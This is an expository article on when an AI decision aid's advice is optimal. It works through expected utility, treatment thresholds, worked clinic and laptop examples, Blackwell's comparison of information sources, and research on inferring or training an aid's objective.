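# When Advice from an AI Decision Aid Is Optimal, and for Which Objective

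## What does it mean for a decision aid's advice to be optimal?

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a forecast, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the choice to them. Hospital software warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, and the nurse decides whether to call a doctor. A route planner lists several ways home, and the driver picks one. A shopper tells a chatbot what she needs a laptop for, the chatbot recommends a model, and she decides whether to buy it.

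The idea of software that advises decision makers is much older than chatbots. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, trace it to largely separate research traditions: decision support systems in management, decision aids in psychology, and expert systems in artificial intelligence. In all of them, the software analyses a problem in a way the user probably would not, then recommends a solution. They remark that an infallible adviser is almost a contradiction in terms. Once people trust a device completely, they hand it the job, as pilots do with an autopilot in good weather, so a system that still only advises nearly always makes some mistakes.

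Good advice is hard to define by its results, because they depend partly on luck. A driver can follow a sensible recommendation into a traffic jam that nobody could have foreseen, and a shopper can ignore one and still be happy with what she bought. Decision theory, the mathematical and philosophical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a standard that does not depend on luck.

### The parts of a decision problem

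A decision problem starts with a set of options, such as the driver's routes, the shopper's laptops, or calling the doctor and waiting. The outcome also depends on something the person does not know, which decision theorists call the state of the world. For the driver, it is the traffic twenty minutes from now. The person has some information about the state, including the aid's output, but not enough to be certain of it. Utility assigns a number to each combination of option and state, and the number is higher the more the person wants that result. The driver's utility may be little more than minutes saved. The shopper's is harder to specify, because she has typed "something light, under a thousand" and has not stated the rest of what she wants.

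With these parts in place, the expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by how probable each state is given the information at hand:

EU(option) = sum over states of P(state | information) × U(option, state)

The optimal decision is the option with the highest expected utility. Regret is the expected utility a person gives up by choosing another option.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) illustrates the definitions with a traveller who must decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is delayed. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is delayed. Suppose that, given her information, the chance of delay is 0.4. Booking then has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.10, and not booking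 has an expected score of 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.02. She should not book, even though the flight is more likely to be on time than delayed. If she does book, her regret is 0.12. With these scores, booking is the better choice only when the chance of delay is below about 0.36.

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should score a choice against the best response to the information the person had. In their example, someone carries an umbrella because the forecast is doubtful, and it doesn't rain. That person still decided well if carrying the umbrella was the best response to the forecast.

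Expected utility also lets someone prefer an option without proof that it is better, though people often presume that such proof is needed. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine someone hurrying home who has records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35, with a similar spread. He has too few records for the difference to be statistically significant. He should still take the 30-minute route, since he has to take one of them and the evidence favours that one.

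### A disease, a treatment and no aid

A small medical example shows how an aid enters the calculation. Of every 1,000 patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint, 200 have a disease, so the probability of disease is 0.2. An untreated patient with the disease suffers a loss of 10, in whatever unit the patients care about. Treatment prevents that loss completely, but its side effects and trouble impose a loss of 1 whether or not the patient is ill. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

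If a patient has the disease with probability p, leaving the patient untreated has an expected loss of 10p, and treating has a loss of 1. Treatment is better when 10p exceeds 1, so the treatment threshold is p = 0.1.

The reasoning goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula for the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease (here 10 − 1 = 9) and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not (here 1). The threshold is again 1/10. B and H are differences between utilities, so the threshold already contains a judgement about how bad the disease is compared with the treatment. Djulbegovic and his co-authors fault the original model for not making the patient's own values explicit.

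A threshold of 10% is realistic. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, report that it is commonly recommended for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who use this threshold accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The prostate-cancer doctor in Vickers and colleagues accepts the same ratio when he says he would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer.

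Without an aid, the clinic's doctor cannot tell the 1,000 patients apart. Each has a 0.2 chance of disease, which is above the treatment threshold of 0.1, so she treats them all, at a loss of 1 per patient. Treating nobody would give an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she knew who was ill, she would treat only those 200, and the average loss over all 1,000 patients would be 0.2. An aid can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.8.

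### Two aids

Suppose the doctor can choose between two software aids. Aid A flags 90% of patients who have the disease and clears 80% of those who don't. Aid B flags 50% of patients who have the disease and clears 98% of those who don't. Neither costs anything to run.

| Per 1,000 patients | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Sick and missed | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy but flagged | 160 | 16 |
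| Healthy and cleared | 640 | 784 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 88.4% |
| Chance of disease after a flag | 0.529 | 0.862 |
| Chance of disease without a flag | 0.030 | 0.113 |
| Average loss if the doctor treats only flagged patients | 0.54 | 1.116 |
| Average loss under the best use of the aid | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Value of the aid | 0.46 | 0 |

Aid A flags 340 patients, of whom 180 are ill, so a flagged patient has a 180/340 = 0.529 probability of being ill, far above the threshold. Of the 660 patients it does not flag, 20 are ill, a probability of 0.030, so on average the doctor loses less by leaving them untreated. If she treats only the flagged patients, her total loss is 340 × 1 for the treatments plus 20 × 10 for the missed cases, which is 540, or 0.54 per patient. Without A, she was losing 1 per patient.

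The difference, 0.46, is the value of the aid. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define this value generally as the lowest expected loss a person can reach without the signal minus the lowest she can reach with it. Equivalently, it is the best expected utility with the signal minus the best without. It is never negative for someone who reasons correctly, because she can always ignore the signal. It is also a ceiling. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the rational agent benchmark, the score of an ideal user, in this way, because nobody restricted to the same signals can expect to do better.

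B flags 116 patients, 100 of whom are ill, so a flag is strong evidence of illness, with a probability of 0.862. Another 100 of the 884 unflagged patients are also ill, a probability of 0.113. When B doesn't flag a patient, the doctor's estimate drops from 0.2 to 0.113, which is still above 0.1. She should therefore treat all the patients, as she did before she had B, so her loss stays at 1 and the aid is worth nothing to her.

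Aid B can be worse than no aid if she simply treats the patients it flags and sends the rest home. Her total loss is then 116 from treatment plus 100 × 10 = 1,000 from missed cases, an average of 1.116 per patient, compared with 1 if she treated everyone. Each unflagged patient she sends home has an expected loss of 1.131, so the regret from not treating that patient is 0.131. Unflagged patients are 88.4% of the total, which gives the extra 0.116. (B's accuracy is also 88.4%, because it happens to miss as many sick patients as it catches.) The value of an aid assumes that the user makes the best use of it, and real users often don't.

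### Accuracy and usefulness

A's errors cause less loss than B's, even though B is better on the usual measure, with 116 mistakes per thousand patients to A's 180. A false alarm adds a loss of 1, for the needless treatment. A missed case adds 9, which is the loss of 10 minus the 1 for the treatment the patient was spared. The loss from errors is thus 160 × 1 + 20 × 9 = 340 for A and 16 × 1 + 100 × 9 = 916 for B. Adding the 200 that the clinic would incur even with perfect knowledge again gives totals of 540 and 1,116.

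Accuracy gives every error equal weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that it ranks systems by their expected cost when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. In the clinic, the two errors would be equally bad if the treatment cost 5. The threshold would then rise to 0.5, and B would beat A, with an average loss of 1.58 against 1.90. For a treatment that costs 1, accuracy picks the wrong aid. Even a program that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate here, within two percentage points of A, but users who followed it would lose 2 each on average.

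Flores and his co-authors give prostate screening as a real case where the assumption is hard to defend. A missed cancer may kill, a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and accuracy fixes the cost ratio between these errors without any input from patients. Yet when they had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at both ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. More than half the papers there used it. This is understandable, because anyone with a list of predictions and outcomes can compute accuracy, whereas measuring usefulness requires knowing how much harm the errors do. But a developer who reports only accuracy has still chosen a cost ratio, without stating it.

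Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the quality of weather forecasts, meaning how well they match the weather, from their value, meaning how much they benefit the people who act on them. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, by Doswell and Brooks, gives the extreme example of a service that is always wrong. For example, it forecasts rain on dry days. Users who realize this can prepare for the opposite of each forecast and do very well. Similarly, an aid in the clinic that flagged every healthy patient and cleared every sick one would have zero accuracy but a value of 0.8, the most any aid can have.

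They concede that the example is contrived and then give a realistic one. A forecaster whose employer measures him by the share of storms he predicts can raise that share by predicting storms more often. This also produces more false alarms, so his forecasts become less useful to a user who is harmed by each false alarm, even as his score rises.

Richardson, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), also measures this gap in *Predictability and economic value*. He uses a model with the same structure as the clinic example, in which a user can either pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L. He expresses a forecast's value as a share of what perfect forecasts would save. On that scale, aid A scores 0.575, and aid B scores −0.145 if the doctor follows it literally. Richardson applied the scale to ECMWF's five-day rain forecasts for the winter of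 2001–02. Users whose protection cost about 0.3 of the potential loss got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from the same forecasts. ECMWF later reported that its single high-resolution forecast also adds no value over long-run averages for users at either end of the range.

In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues hold that a model's makers cannot say doctors should use it just because it ranks patients well or is calibrated. A model ranks patients well if it gives higher probabilities to those who turn out to be ill. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients have the disease, so that about 30% of the patients it puts at 30% have it. B's warnings, for example, are right six times out of seven, yet B should not change any decision in the clinic.

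### Optimal relative to what?

B is worthless in that clinic, but a small change to the clinic can make it useful. Suppose the disease is a little rarer among the patients, with a probability of 15%. Without an aid, the doctor would still treat everyone and lose 1. But a patient whom B does not flag now has only an 8.3% chance of disease, which is below the threshold for treatment. Sending those patients home lowers the average loss to 0.842, so B is now worth 0.158, with the same error rates as before. Pauker and Kassirer described this pattern for diagnostic tests. Below one threshold a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a second, higher one she should treat without testing. If B is free, its thresholds are about 0.4% and 17.9%, so the original clinic, at 20%, is just above the range where B is useful.

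The value of an aid also depends on which options the doctor has. Suppose the original clinic also offers a milder treatment that adds 0.3 to the loss but prevents half of the loss from the disease. Without an aid, nobody would choose it, because at a probability of 0.2 its expected loss is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, while the loss from full treatment is 1. But for patients B leaves unflagged, the milder treatment has an expected loss of about 0.87, which is lower than that of either full treatment or none. The doctor therefore gives flagged patients full treatment and the rest the milder one. Her average loss falls to 0.88, so B's value rises from zero to about 0.12 even though B itself hasn't changed.

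The value of advice also depends on what the user already knows. Amin and colleagues distinguish the value of an AI signal on its own from its marginal value, the amount it adds to the person's own information. If A uses only the blood test that the doctor has just read and tells her nothing new, its marginal value is zero however well it performs alone. A signal can also have no value alone but add value to the person's own information. Amin and colleagues describe how this can happen when the disease is rare, treatment requires a fairly high probability, and the AI and the doctor have independent evidence that is too weak separately to justify treatment. It happens with the clinic's numbers if the disease has a probability of 0.01 and the doctor's own examination is exactly as accurate as aid A and independent of it given the patient's condition. One positive finding raises the probability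 to 0.043, which is too low to treat, but two raise it to 0.17, which is high enough. Either source alone therefore has no value, but using both cuts the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.067.

A claim that a decision aid gives optimal advice is incomplete unless it specifies an objective, a set of options, a body of information and a user. Changing any of these can turn the best recommendation into a poor one. The user matters because of both what she knows and how she will respond to the message. Optimal advice is the message that leads to the highest expected utility once her response is taken into account, and with an imperfect user that may not be a plain statement of the optimal decision.

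### A wrong forecast and a wrong objective

Advice can fail to be optimal for two different reasons that look the same to the user. For example, suppose a patient in the clinic has a true probability of disease of 0.4, given everything anyone could know about him. Treating him has a loss of 1 and not treating him has an expected loss of 4, so he should get the treatment.

One aid advises a man against a biopsy because it underestimates his risk. Vickers and colleagues describe what happens when every prediction from a working model is divided by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so a score based on ranking does not change, but a man with a 40% risk is told that his risk is 4% and declines a biopsy he should have had. This is a forecast error, because the aid applies the right threshold to the wrong probability.

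Another aid correctly calculates the probability as 0.4 and also advises the patient against treatment. Its developers tuned it for accuracy, so it recommends treatment only above 0.5. This is an objective error, because the probability is correct but the threshold is based on an objective other than the patient's. The patient sees the same advice from both aids, and if he follows it, his regret is 3 in either case.

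The two faults are detected in different ways. Researchers can find a forecast error by following the patients. When they discover that 40% of those the faulty model put at 4% were ill, they can correct its estimates. Following the accuracy-tuned aid's patients reveals no discrepancy, because about 40% of those it put at 40% were ill. More data and a better model would not change its recommendation. To find its fault, somebody has to ask how much a missed case harms the patient compared with a needless treatment, and records of outcomes don't contain the answer.

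The flight example has the same structure. Hullman and colleagues replace their scoring with a simpler rule, under which the traveller loses 50 cents for either kind of mistake. With a 0.4 chance of delay, she should book under this rule but not under the original one. A researcher who paid people by one rule and graded them by the other would therefore count some correct decisions as errors.

Both faults can occur in one system, and they can hide each other. An aid that overstates every modest risk fivefold and recommends treatment above 0.5 will recommend it for patients whose true risk is above 0.1, who do need it. If an auditor finds that the probabilities are inflated and has them corrected, the forecasts become accurate but the advice gets worse, because the aid no longer recommends treatment for patients with a risk between 0.1 and 0.5.

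## How does the best advice change when the objective changes?

So far, every patient in the clinic, including Rosa, has lost 10 from untreated disease and 1 from treatment. Tom has the same complaint as Rosa and the same 0.2 probability of disease, but he repairs watches for a living, and the drug would make his hands shake for weeks. He would lose 4 from treatment, so his treatment threshold is 4/10 = 0.4.

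Rosa and Tom each have an expected loss of 2 without treatment. Rosa should take the treatment, since her loss with it is 1. Tom should refuse it, since his loss with it is 4, and if the doctor treats him anyway, his regret is 4 − 2 = 2. An aid that gives them both the same recommendation is wrong for one of them, no matter how accurate its forecast is.

Rosa and Tom should choose differently only when the probability of disease is between 0.1 and 0.4. With Aid A, the probability is 0.529 for flagged patients and 0.030 for unflagged ones. Both are outside that range, so Rosa and Tom should both follow A's recommendation. With Aid B, the probability for unflagged patients is 0.113, so Rosa should take the treatment and Tom should not. If an aid could identify with certainty who was ill, everyone who finds the treatment less bad than the disease would want the same advice. Objectives therefore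 matter in this clinic because the forecasts are uncertain. Two laptop shoppers, by contrast, could know everything about every model and still want different ones.

### The ranking of the aids reverses

For 1,000 patients like Tom, a doctor with no aid would treat nobody, at an average loss of 2. If she follows A, she treats 340 patients at a loss of 4 each and misses 20 cases at a loss of 10 each, which averages 1.56 per patient. If she follows B, she treats 116 and misses 100, which averages 1.464. A therefore reduces the average loss by 0.44 and B reduces it by 0.536, so B is the better aid for Tom. A was better for Rosa, for whom it was worth 0.46 and B was worth nothing.

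The aids make the same errors as before, but the errors are weighted differently. For Rosa, a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while for Tom it is only one and a half times as bad (6 against 4). B suits Tom better because it makes few false alarms and many misses.

| Loss from treatment | Treatment threshold | Value of aid A | Value of aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
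| 1 (Rosa) | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.768 |
| 3.57 | 0.357 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| 4 (Tom) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.536 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.304 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The two aids are equally good when the treatment costs about 3.57. Patients with a very low threshold should take the treatment whatever either aid reports, and patients with a very high threshold should refuse it regardless, so neither aid helps either group.

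### When is one aid better for everybody?

The value of an aid calculated above applies to one decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, contrasts this with a universal ordering, which ranks one signal above another only if the first is more useful for all decision problems. The statistician David Blackwell worked out that ordering. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls a source of information such as aid A an "experiment", meaning anything whose output has different probabilities in different states of the world.

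Suppose a fault in A's software loses half of its flags at random. The faulty version flags 45% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A doctor with the working version could imitate the faulty one by tossing a coin at each flag and ignoring the flag on tails, so she can do at least as well as a doctor with the faulty version, whatever her patients' objectives. Theorists call the faulty version a garbling of A, meaning that it adds noise to A's output and the noise is the same whether or not the patient is ill.

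Blackwell also proved the converse, which is harder to show. As *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates the theorem, every rational decision maker does at least as well with P as with Q, in every decision problem, exactly when Q is a garbling of P. So if Q is anything other than P with added noise, Q is the better source for some objective. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* expresses the same ordering in terms of losses. With the better source, a person can achieve every combination of average losses, one for each state, that the worse source allows.

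By the theorem's test, neither A nor B is a noisy copy of the other. To turn A into B, the doctor would have to keep only five in nine of A's flags, chosen at random, so that half of the sick patients still had one. But 11% of healthy patients would still have one too, compared with 2% under B. To turn B into A, she would have to add flags at random until 90% of the sick patients had one, which would also flag about 80% of healthy patients, compared with 20% under A.

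Rosa and Tom had already settled the question. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if two utility functions strictly rank two sources in opposite orders, neither source can be a garbling of the other.

With only two states, Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) notes, the comparison reduces to the two kinds of error, here false alarms and misses. *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture from the open-source economics project QuantEcon, explains that a more informative source spreads the user's resulting probabilities further apart. For aids that only flag or clear, one aid is better for everybody if the range between its two probabilities contains the other's. A moves the doctor's estimate to 0.030 or 0.529, and B moves it to 0.113 or 0.862. A is better at ruling the disease out and B is better at ruling it in, so neither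 range contains the other. An aid that flagged 90% of the sick and only 2% of the healthy would move the estimate to 0.025 or 0.918. That range contains both of the others, so every patient should prefer this aid. A doctor who runs A and B together also does at least as well as with either alone, since she can disregard one of them.

Accuracy can't replace this test. If the probability of disease were 15%, the faulty version of A would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the working version. A developer who tuned for accuracy would leave the fault in, even though no patient could benefit from it.

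Pairs like A and B are common. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" and notes that it leaves many experiments unranked. The paper proposes a looser order based on the worst-case ratio between the values of two sources. A and B remain unranked under this order too, because each is worth nothing to some patients whom the other helps.

Another way to rank more pairs is to consider fewer objectives. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers only problems where states and actions have a natural order and higher actions are more valuable in higher states, as when stronger treatment suits more advanced disease. This doesn't help rank A and B, because Rosa's and Tom's problems both have that structure. Knowing roughly where the patients' thresholds lie would help. If they are all below 0.357, A is at least as good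 as B for every patient, and the clinic can buy A without knowing anyone's exact objective.

### Changes that leave the advice alone

Some changes to an objective have no effect on the best advice. If Tom multiplies all his losses by 100, he compares 400 with 200 instead of 4 with 2 and still refuses the treatment. If he adds a loss of 3 for the afternoon he wasted at the clinic, he compares 7 with 5. The added amount can even depend on the state, as long as it does not depend on what he chooses. Suppose the disease leaves a scar that costs him 5 with or without treatment. Both options then lose an extra 5p, and his threshold is still 0.4. In general, for any positive number a and any amount b that depends only on the state,

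U′(option, state) = a × U(option, state) + b(state)

puts the options in the same order as U at every probability. Rescaling does change the size of the regret, so Tom's regret of 2 is worse than a regret of 1 for Rosa only if a unit of loss means the same to both of them.

An objective can therefore be very different from the user's goal and still produce optimal advice. Suppose a hospital spends $500 on each treatment and $5,000 on each untreated case, and its aid minimises spending. The aid applies a threshold of 0.1, the same as Rosa's, even though her suffering is not part of the calculation. The same aid gives Tom bad advice whenever his probability of disease is between 0.1 and 0.4.

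Under uncertainty, the best advice depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Tom's best outcome is to be healthy and untreated (a loss of 0), then comes treatment (4), and the worst is to be ill and untreated (10). Squaring the losses gives 0, 16 and 100, in the same order. But at a 0.2 probability of illness, going untreated now has an expected loss of 20 and treatment a loss of 16, so the advice changes to treatment. A developer who knows only how Tom ranks the outcomes therefore cannot work out his threshold.

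### Dominated options

An aid can rule out a few things without knowing much about the user. Suppose the shopper who asked for "something light, under a thousand" is choosing among four laptops that differ only in weight and price.

| Laptop | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.0 kg | $980 |
| Middle | 1.5 kg | $850 |
| Cheap | 2.0 kg | $600 |
| Heavy | 2.1 kg | $900 |

One laptop dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that matters to her and better in at least one. The cheap laptop dominates the heavy one because it is both lighter and cheaper. Nobody who prefers a lighter, cheaper laptop would rank the heavy one first.

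None of the other three dominates another, and each is best under some objective. For example, the middle laptop, which weighs 1.5 kg and costs $850, is the unique best choice for a shopper who assigns a utility of 1 to every laptop within those two limits and 0 to the rest. Any other laptop within the limits would be at least as light and as cheap, so it would either dominate the middle one or be identical to it, and no such laptop is for sale. The result still holds if she also values every further gram and dollar saved, provided the extra value is small enough. The same proof works for any undominated option.

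Many aids score products with a weighted sum, which here means putting a fixed dollar value on each kilogram saved. The middle laptop beats the light one only if the shopper would pay less than $260 to save a kilogram, and it beats the cheap one only if she would pay more than $500. No amount satisfies both conditions, so an aid that uses a weighted sum would never recommend the middle laptop, even to the shopper with a weak back and $850 to spend.

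When a seller calls a laptop the optimal choice without naming an objective, the claim rules out only the heavy one, because each of the other three is optimal for some customer.

### Can a user infer the objective from the recommendations?

A shopper can try to infer an aid's unstated objective from its recommendations, but a single recommendation doesn't tell her much. The light laptop is the lightest of the four and also the most expensive, so an aid that recommends it could be minimising weight or maximising the shop's revenue. A choice between the middle laptop and the heavy one would show which, because an aid that minimises weight would recommend the middle one and an aid that maximises revenue would recommend the heavy one. Economists call this method revealed preference, and it normally assumes that the chooser knows which options are available.

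Kops and Tsakas (2026) drop that assumption in *Choice via AI*. Their adviser has a strict ranking of the options and an "interpretation", a rule that converts the menu it receives into the menu it acts on. It recommends the highest-ranked option on the interpreted menu, and that option may not be on the real one. For example, a shopping chatbot might mistake one laptop's listing for that of a similar model that has sold out. The basic version of the theory places one restriction on misreading, called monotonicity, which requires that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the interpreted one.

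This makes it harder to draw conclusions. If the aid recommends the light laptop when the shop has the light and the middle ones, it may rank the light one higher, or it may have overlooked the middle one. The shopper can rule out the second explanation if the aid recommends the middle laptop from some smaller menu, because by monotonicity the middle laptop is then also on the interpreted version of every larger menu. If the aid recommends the light laptop from one of those larger menus, it must rank the light one above the middle one.

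The No Shifted Cycles condition rules out circular inferences of this kind. Suppose that, at each step in a chain of different options, the adviser recommends one option from some menu and the next option from a larger menu. The condition forbids the adviser from also recommending the last option in the chain from one menu and the first from a larger one. For example, if the adviser recommends the middle laptop when the shop has nothing else, and the light one when the shop has both, it must rank light above middle. If it recommends the middle laptop again once the cheap one is also in stock, the same reasoning implies that it ranks middle above light, so no ranking fits. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations satisfies the condition exactly when some ranking and some monotonic interpretation could have produced it.

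An adviser can pass this test without sharing the user's goal. In their example with three options, the user ranks x above y and y above z. The recommendations satisfy No Shifted Cycles, but they show only that the adviser ranks x above y, so it could rank z first, second or last.

The laptops show how this can happen. Suppose the shopper prefers the light laptop to the middle one and the middle one to the cheap one. From every menu with two or three of these laptops, the aid recommends the one she would have chosen. When only the cheap laptop is in stock, it recommends the middle one. The aid has therefore never recommended the cheap laptop. This could be because it ranks that laptop last, as she does, or because it ranks it first but always mistakes its listing for the middle one's. Either way, the aid has agreed with her on every real choice she has faced. But if it ranks the cheap laptop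 first and the developers fix the misreading, it will start recommending that laptop whenever it is in stock.

Kops and Tsakas recover the ranking by assuming more about the misreading. Under what they call double monotonicity, one interpreted menu contains another exactly when the real menus do. The adviser can then make only one sort of mistake, which is to relabel the options consistently, so that it never takes two different options for the same one. An observer can check for this pattern in the recommendations:

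- Different single-option menus must lead to different recommendations.
- Recommendations from pairs must not go round in a cycle.
- An option that the adviser recommends from a small menu and from a large one must also be its recommendation from any menu in between.

The shopper's aid fails the first check because it recommends the middle laptop whether the only one in stock is the middle one or the cheap one. If an adviser passes all three checks, we can infer how it reads each option from the single-option menus, and then infer its whole ranking from the menus it reads as pairs.

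Such an adviser can still recommend options the user doesn't have. In another of their examples, the adviser reads x as y, y as z and z as x, and on four of the seven possible menus it recommends an option that isn't on the menu. Adding the condition that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing removes the problem. Under this condition and double monotonicity, the adviser must read every menu correctly. Its recommendations then satisfy the standard test of rational choice in economics, under which someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available.

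Kops and Tsakas show that if the sole requirement is that the aid recommend only what is in stock, its recommendations reveal nothing about the ranking. The aid may be considering just one laptop from each menu, in which case its recommendations are compatible with any ranking. If the interpretation is also monotonic, the ranking can again be fully recovered.

These results are hard to use on a real product. They assume that the observer can see the recommendation from every possible menu, and 20 laptops make more than a million menus. They also assume that the adviser always gives the same answer to the same menu, which chatbots often don't do. Kops and Tsakas leave random recommendations to future work. Finally, the observer recovers only a ranking, which is not enough to determine what to do under uncertainty, as Tom's squared losses showed.

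In the clinic, a bad forecast can make it impossible to infer the aid's objective from its advice, as a misread menu does in the shop. An aid that applies Rosa's threshold of 0.1 but divides every probability by four makes the same recommendation for every patient as an aid with correct probabilities and Tom's threshold of 0.4. However many recommendations the doctor saw, she could not tell which aid she had unless it also displayed its probabilities.

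## Should the objective be built into the aid or left to the user?

For Rosa, a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who knows this can use it at any of three points. The developer can train the model with each missed case weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm. The developer can instead train the model only to estimate the probability of disease, and have the software compare each estimate with Rosa's threshold of 0.1 before it displays "treat" or "don't treat". Or the developer can display the estimate and leave the comparison to Rosa.

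The choice of design matters because no real model can identify with certainty who is ill, and because the clinic also has patients like Tom.

### What a bare recommendation leaves out

Suppose the clinic's patients fall into three equal groups, with disease probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6. An aid can identify which group a patient is in, but nothing more. Untreated disease still causes a loss of 10, and treatment causes a loss of 1 for patients like Rosa and 4 for patients like Tom.

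An aid built for Rosa displays "treat" for everyone whose probability is above 0.1, which covers the middle and upper groups. Patients like Rosa who follow it lose 0.5, 1 and 1 in the three groups, an average of 0.83. Patients like Tom who follow it lose 0.5, 4 and 4, an average of 2.83. If the aid displayed the probabilities instead, patients like Tom would refuse treatment in the middle group. Their loss in that group would fall from 4 to 2, and their average loss would fall to 2.17.

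Tom cannot make up the difference by interpreting the recommendation more carefully. From "treat," he can infer that he is in one of the upper two groups, whose average probability is 0.4. That equals his threshold, so he expects to lose 4 whether he takes the drug or not. His average loss across all groups is 2.83 with or without the aid, so the aid built for Rosa does not help him. An aid built for Tom, which displays "treat" only above 0.4, does not help Rosa either. Patients for whom it does not display "treat" have an average probability of 0.125, which is still high enough that she should take the drug.

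| What the patient sees | Rosa's average loss | Tom's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2.83 |
| "Treat" above 0.1 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| "Treat" above 0.4 | 1 | 2.17 |
| The probability | 0.83 | 2.17 |

The table assumes that patients make the best use of whatever they see. If they do, no patient can prefer a bare recommendation to the forecast, because the recommendation is the forecast with some of the detail removed (a garbling, in Blackwell's sense).

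The probabilities are this useful because they are calibrated. Of the patients to whom the aid gives a probability of 0.2, 20% are ill, so Rosa, Tom and any other patient can compare their probability directly with their own threshold, whatever it is. They don't have to correct the probability or know how the model works.

A calibrated forecast lets people act well on the information it carries, but it may not carry much. An aid that reported 0.283, the overall frequency, for every patient would be calibrated but useless. An aid that merged the lower two groups and reported either 0.125 or 0.6 would also be calibrated but useless to Rosa, because she would treat at both numbers and lose 1. Tom would still lose only 2.17, because he refuses treatment in both of the groups that were merged.

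### Training on the objective can backfire

Showing the probability helps Tom, but a developer serving only Rosa might still expect to help her most by training the model on her objective. Autor, Caplin and colleagues call this expectation the "aligned learning premise" in *Misaligned by Design* (2025). They tested it in two applications and found it false in both.

One application was diagnosing chest X-rays. The researchers used 91,324 images, each labeled with either one disease or no finding, and trained a neural network to give a probability to every label. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. In the weighted version, the penalty counted 99 times as much when the correct label was pneumonia as when it was anything else. With only two labels, a ratio of 99 to 1 means the user should act as if the patient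 has pneumonia whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 0.01.

For comparison, they trained the same network without the weights and applied them to its output afterwards. With two labels and an estimated probability q, the adjustment is

adjusted output = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

This adjustment turns 0.01 into 0.5, so the user can pick the label with the larger adjusted number. The adjusted number also minimises the weighted penalty for a network whose best estimate is q, so the researchers could score both networks on that penalty. The network trained on the weighted penalty scored worse, even though the comparison favoured it.

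The researchers repeated the comparison with three other diseases. They also ran it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures, using a different kind of network and putting the extra weight on cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five training runs. Utility here is a count of correct labels, with the same 99-to-1 weights.

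| Label with extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
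| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For every label except infiltration, even the worst run with the weights applied after training had a lower weighted loss than the best run with the weights applied during training. The objective still has to be included at some stage, because leaving the weights out altogether gave a higher weighted loss than training with them.

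Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things that a loss function rewards: choosing the right output given what the network already knows, and learning to tell cases apart. The weights reward choosing correctly because they push the network to report pneumonia on slight evidence. But they also push nearly all its outputs towards 1, which leaves little reward for learning.

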